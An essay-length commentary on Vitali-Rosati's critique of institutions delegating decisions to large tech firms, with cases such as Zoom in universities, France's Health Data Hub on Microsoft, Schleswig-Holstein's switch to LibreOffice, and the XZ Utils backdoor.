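Ease of use makes tools accessible to more people. Someone with a memory impairment may depend on menus that stay in the same place, and a retired person who has to file taxes online may not want to study the website first. Praising complicated design means favoring tools that are hardest for people with the least time, energy or training to spare. The best reply is that a tool can spare people from looking inside it without preventing them from doing so. Designers can provide a simple screen and a way to see how the tool works underneath, as Stylo's graphical interface attempts to do. I think this reply succeeds, but it means giving up the praise of ugly and complicated design.

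Everyone also relies on things they don't understand, and life would be impossible otherwise. Few people who take aspirin could explain its chemistry. But independent chemists can test aspirin and regulators can withdraw it, while a closed program is much harder for outsiders to check. This defence is strong, although it changes the aim from every user understanding the software to someone independent being able to inspect it.

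Some evidence suggests that familiar devices give people a false sense of understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood things like zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how they worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. This supports the Aladdin comparison, although people lowered their ratings after being asked for an explanation, not after a device failed.

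The most direct objection is that failures mainly annoy people. In *Frustration: Still a Common User Experience*, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023) estimated that their participants lost between 11 and 20 percent of their computer time to frustrating problems, most of which had happened to the same people before. If breakdowns regularly taught users how their tools work, problems should recur less often, although understanding a fault in closed software doesn't let them repair it. Many people restart the machine or call support, and at work that is often what their employer wants.

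Vitali-Rosati's best answer would be that people can learn from a failure together, even if few of them investigate it. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted many online services, including Signal, a messaging app whose code is free software. Many Signal users learned only then that the app relied on Amazon's servers. Engineers and journalists explained this in the news, and the outage gave users a reason to listen.

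### Hard-to-read type

Psychologists have tested the more general idea that difficulty makes people think. Alter and colleagues (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the half who got the puzzles in ordinary type, 90 percent made at least one mistake, compared with 35 percent of those who got them in small grey type that was hard to read. The researchers concluded that the effort of reading had made the students distrust their first answer.

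The result became famous, but later research didn't support it. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering more than 7,000 people. People solved an average of 1.43 out of three puzzles in easy-to-read type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type, which also slowed them down slightly. The team looked for groups or settings in which hard-to-read type helped, and found none.

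This counts against the claim that an awkward interface makes its users more thoughtful in general, which the 2022 lecture roughly depends on. It counts less against his claim about bugs, because the grey type had nothing to do with the puzzle and nobody asked the participants whether it had made them curious about typography. A bug stops the work, and Vitali-Rosati expects it to direct attention to the tool. To test that, researchers could give one group a program that fails visibly, a second group one that runs smoothly, and a third group a short explanation and no bug. They could later ask all three how the program works and what they would use instead. I would guess that the third group would do best.

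## What dependence on large firms costs universities and citizens

Vitali-Rosati's claim about delegation applies to institutions as well as individual users. In his view, a university, hospital or public office that adopts a ready-made service also lets the supplier make decisions about values, access and working life.

Vitali-Rosati argues that institutions often don't know which decisions they have delegated to large firms and can't take those decisions back. Delegating isn't a fault in itself, and few universities generate their own electricity. But delegating a decision is sensible only if the institution knows what the decision is and can take it back later.

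Vitali-Rosati's life without a smartphone shows on a small scale how this dependence affects citizens. The description of a 2026 Radio-Canada programme in his laboratory's Zotero library mentions absurd situations, such as struggling to prove one's identity to a bank or to get into a show. Bank customers came to need a phone running Apple's or Google's software because banks chose a convenient way to check identity, not because any legislature required it.

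Debouy lists Zoom, the management of work, and health data among the book's cases without going into detail. The details below come from other sources.

### Zoom in the classroom

In the spring of 2020, universities had days to move their teaching online. Monella (2021), in *Istruzione e GAFAM*, reports that Italian schools and universities relied almost entirely on Google, Microsoft and Zoom, and that public debate greatly underestimated the risks to students' personal data. French schoolteachers often bypassed the official platforms and used WhatsApp, Snapchat or Discord to try to keep in touch with their pupils, but still lost contact with about one in ten.

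Some critics worry more about what came afterwards. In *Pandémie de privatisation dans l'enseignement supérieur*, Derrac reposts a summary in which the education researchers Ben Williamson and Anna Hogan argue that the pandemic gave companies an exceptional opportunity, first to supply quick fixes for closed campuses and then to help design university reforms.

A university that holds seminars on Zoom may not have the final say over them. In September 2020, two professors at San Francisco State University planned a Zoom discussion with Leila Khaled, who took part in plane hijackings in 1969 and 1970 and belongs to a Palestinian group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. The university's president defended their right to hold it, but Zoom refused to carry it, citing US anti-terrorism law. Whether or not Zoom read the law correctly, it overruled the university's decision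 on a matter of academic freedom. Many academics protested, and in 2021 Zoom agreed to leave most complaints about the content of university meetings to the universities.

Zoom also advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even the company from listening in, and users had no easy way to check the claim. In November 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the claim had been untrue since at least 2016, because Zoom kept the encryption keys.

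In an activist text, Constant, a Brussels arts organisation, points out that schools can't solve such problems by running their own version of Zoom or Teams, even if they pool their resources. The companies don't release the source code, and they run the services in their own data centres. Schools can instead run BigBlueButton, a free program for online teaching that began at Carleton University in Ottawa in 2007. To use it at scale, a university needs servers and people to maintain them, which is hard to arrange in a week but quite possible in a year. The emergency in 2020 is therefore a better reason for having adopted services like Zoom and Teams than for still using them.

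### Employees and patients

When employers use software to manage work, its supplier makes some of the decisions. In late 2020 Microsoft added a Productivity Score to its office suite. Managers could look up how many days out of the past 28 a named employee had sent email, used chat or turned on the camera in a meeting. Employers could choose whether to look at this data, but Microsoft had already decided what counted as productive, and its measures favoured heavy use of its own features.

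Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher in Vienna, publicised the feature, and about a week later Microsoft said it would remove the names. Christl was an outsider with little to lose, but an employee who wanted to object would have had to know about the score and then complain to the people reading it.

France set up its Health Data Hub in 2019 to bring together medical data from hospitals, health insurance and other sources for research, including research with AI. Officials chose Microsoft to host it without a dedicated call for bids. The records don't include names, and patients can object to the reuse of their data. But patients had no say in the choice of host, and most of them probably didn't know that officials had chosen one.

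The people who did object had training and an organisation behind them. InterHop, an association that promotes free software in health care, joined a legal challenge to the hub. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court declined to suspend the hub but accepted that US authorities might ask Microsoft for data. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2021) records that InterHop's president, Adrien Parrot, a doctor and engineer, and Juliette Alibert, a lawyer, spoke to deputies at a February 2021 hearing on health data and digital sovereignty.

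By then the health minister had promised to leave Microsoft within two years, but the data was still on Microsoft's servers when the deadline passed. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive, Anton Carniaux, told a Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without French consent, though he said this had never happened. Of the book's cases, this one best fits the word "delegation", because the state knew what it was handing over, at least once people had complained, and still couldn't quickly take it back.

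### Word and the cloud

In August 2025 Microsoft announced that Word for Windows would automatically save new documents to the cloud, either in OneDrive, its own storage service, or in another cloud location the user chooses. Microsoft presents the change mainly as protection against losing work, but also mentions that Copilot, its AI assistant, can help with the file from the start. Users who prefer to keep new files on their own computer can turn this off in Word's settings.

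The news reached scholars who were already looking for ways to stop depending on large firms. *Ressources (Vrac)*, a list of links from Linux pour les SHS for people in the humanities and social sciences who are learning Linux, includes a report on it.

Microsoft announced the change openly and let people refuse it, so it is a better example of a company making a decision for users through a default setting than of concealment. A sociologist who types up confidential interviews may have promised an ethics committee to keep the files on one computer. To keep that promise, the sociologist now has to know about the box, which was not necessary before. However, the new default will save some people from losing a thesis chapter to a broken disk, which has probably happened to many more people than losing one to a foreign court order.

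### Europe's foreign suppliers

The European Parliament stated in a resolution of 22 January 2026 that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Marconi cites this figure in *Reframing Open Strategic Autonomy in the EU Digital Ecosystem* and adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over two-thirds of the European cloud market.

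The 80 percent figure doesn't quite measure what Vitali-Rosati criticises, because the Parliament was concerned with where suppliers are based, whereas he objects to closed code and the lack of choice. If a French company sold universities a payroll program with closed code, Europe would look less dependent, but his objection would still apply. Conversely, American programmers have written a great deal of free software.

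Location matters to citizens because it helps determine which laws apply to their data. But Marconi explains that US laws such as the CLOUD Act can require American companies to provide access to data even when they store it in Europe. Understanding these laws does not give users any more protection from them.

### The digital garden

Vitali-Rosati's remedy begins with digital literacy, and users work out their needs before they compare products. For instance, a department choosing a video service might ask whether it wants to record seminars at all and whether anyone should be able to count attendees. If it starts from a list of Zoom's features, it will probably decide both questions without noticing.

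Free software comes next, including tools that universities build themselves, such as Stylo. Vitali-Rosati's central image for the remedy is the garden, which he takes from Epicurus and contrasts with Henry Ford. Debouy summarizes his idea of freedom as depending as little as possible on the large firms' technologies. Epicurus wrote something similar about self-sufficiency in his *Letter to Menoeceus*. He wanted people to be able to manage with little when they had to, though not to live that way all the time, and thought this ability would help them enjoy luxuries more. By that standard, someone who searches with Google is still fairly free if losing it tomorrow would be only a nuisance.

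Ford is closer to Vitali-Rosati than he seems. In *My Life and Work*, Ford wrote that machines are "useful only as they set us free to live", and he thought that people had to understand machines better if they wanted time to enjoy the birds and the trees. That sounds rather like digital literacy. The two probably differ over where life takes place. Ford thought it starts when the machine has finished its job, while Vitali-Rosati thinks that people now do much of their reading, writing and meeting inside the machine, so they need to care what that environment is like.

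Epicurus is also an awkward model because he advised his followers to stay out of politics. Retreating to a private garden wouldn't help the bank customer without a smartphone. Vitali-Rosati avoids some of this difficulty by making his garden a collective one. He also wants several digital worlds, presumably including some he wouldn't want to live in. In his interview with *Usbek & Rica*, translated by the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, he rejected the idea of "replacing the digital 'bad guy' with the digital 'good guy'".

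### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft

The largest recent attempt to leave Microsoft's software is in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state. In April 2024 its government decided to move about 30,000 workstations from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, and it also plans to replace Windows with Linux. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries, from Microsoft's programs to the free programs Open-Xchange and Thunderbird.

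By December 2025 almost 80 percent of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. The rest still needed Word or Excel because specialised programs depended on them. By its own figures, the government expected to save over 15 million euros in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of 9 million euros that year. These figures are unlikely to include the hours employees spent learning the new software. The email move went particularly badly for some staff, including in the courts, who complained of outages and delays. The minister in charge, Dirk Schrödter, had to acknowledge the problems in a letter to staff.

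The result is mixed by Vitali-Rosati's standards. A clerk in Kiel has no more choice of program than before, since the state decided for everyone, but the state has gained some choice. If it becomes unhappy with the company that maintains its email system, it can hire another to work on the same code, which it could not do with Outlook.

The move may also be temporary. Munich spent nearly ten years moving some 15,000 city computers to Linux, and in 2017 its council voted to go back to Windows.

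### Time, skill and upkeep

Published reviewers have not pressed these objections against the book. They come from other writers and from what has happened to free software.

People often know what they would prefer but don't have time for it. In *Autorite des machines*, Constantinidis (2025) wants to give GAFAM as little data as possible and uses DuckDuckGo, a search engine that collects less personal data, for most purposes, but switches to Google when pressed for time. Constantinidis is already digitally literate, so better digital literacy wouldn't help here.

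Vitali-Rosati's reply, as far as he has one, is that the hurry is part of the problem. Debouy takes the book's final lesson to be that bugs force people to take the time to think. That is reasonable advice for a university that sets its own deadlines, but less useful to a courier who has to accept the next job on an app within seconds. A professor also loses less by refusing a smartphone than most people would.

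Free tools don't always take more time. *Horizons numériques en éducation* cites the media player VLC and the 3D modelling program Blender as proven successes, and VLC is very easy to use. The obstacle to adopting programs like these is habit more than difficulty. Siabato (2014), in *L'apport du logiciel libre et gratuit dans l'enseignement supérieur*, put part of the blame on teachers, who presented proprietary tools as the only serious option when free ones could already compete.

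Leaving a social network is harder than replacing a media player, because the other users stay behind. The website of Vitali-Rosati's own laboratory, the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, lists accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube as well as on Mastodon, a free alternative to X. A research group that wants the public to know about its work can hardly avoid the large platforms.

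A further objection is that people can have access to code without understanding it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone had spent two years winning the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer and then planted a back door. Anyone could have examined the program, but nobody else had found the problem. Still, the episode fits Vitali-Rosati's account of bugs unusually well, because a small malfunction made Freund look and the open code let him find the cause.

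Free software needs upkeep, which can overwork its maintainers. Everyone has the right to fork a free program, meaning to copy it and develop it separately, and this protects users if its developers start to behave badly. But Zoethical's *Free Software Syndicates*, which favours free software, acknowledges that few people can keep a fork going without substantial help from a community. Shared software therefore needs paid maintainers. Stylo has them because a research chair, grants and a French public infrastructure support it, and it could lose them when a grant ends.

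### Law and public purchasing

Regulators can sometimes achieve what individual choice can't. Schools in Helsingør, Denmark, gave pupils Google accounts. In 2019 a father, Jesper Graugaard, complained after learning that his son's school account had let the boy post on YouTube under his full name. Graugaard could have bought his son a different computer, but that wouldn't have helped the other pupils. The Danish data protection authority eventually banned the town's schools from using Google's laptops and software until they had assessed the risks properly. It later relaxed the ban, but in January 2024 it ordered 53 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google for purposes the law didn't cover.

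The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and in 2025 the European Commission fined Apple and Meta under it. But Marconi reports that companies contest such decisions, enforcement is uneven across the EU, and the US government has threatened to retaliate. She also describes a "sovereignty paradox", in which European governments call for independence and then sign agreements with American cloud companies.

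Public purchasing may matter most, because a government or university spends its own money and can spend it differently without anyone's permission. Digital literacy also seems most useful here, since a purchasing officer has to know to ask whether the university can export its data in a usable form, who may read it, and what leaving would cost in five years. A few hundred such officers in Europe asking these questions would probably do more for everyone's freedom than several million people changing their browsers.

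### Generative AI

Vitali-Rosati often spoke in public about AI in 2026. According to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, he had a public conversation in March with the philosopher Anne Alombert about her book on artificial stupidity, and on 15 May he discussed the challenges of AI and people's relationship with the virtual world on the Radio-Canada programme *Plein phare*. At a journalism festival that weekend, he was due to join a panel called "Your Relationship with AI" and give a talk with Chloé Sondervost on how to escape "the algorithmic game". The notices for these events give their topics but not his positions.

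A conference in Nice in April, which listed Vitali-Rosati as a speaker, came closer to the themes of his book. Its organisers wrote that the mass, uncritical adoption of products from a few technology companies makes it necessary to rethink what texts and images are. He may or may not fully agree with them.

His talk in Montréal the same month, "From Answers to Models: Rethinking AI through the Greek Anthology", gives a better hint of his own view. The talk was about an AI project that his laboratory had developed around its edition of the poems. The title suggests that he would rather scholars build and examine models than ask a commercial service for answers, which would fit the idea of the garden.

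The commercial services are hard to avoid, however. By January 2026, more than 80 percent of the people in the EU who used AI chatbots used ChatGPT, according to Marconi. OpenAI, its maker, isn't one of the five GAFAM companies, but it has relied heavily on Microsoft's money and data centres. Someone at the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities apparently used ChatGPT to write or translate the English notices on the laboratory's site for the *Plein phare* interview and the journalism festival. The notices contain leftover ChatGPT formatting code, hidden from visitors, that includes the model's name, GPT-5.5.
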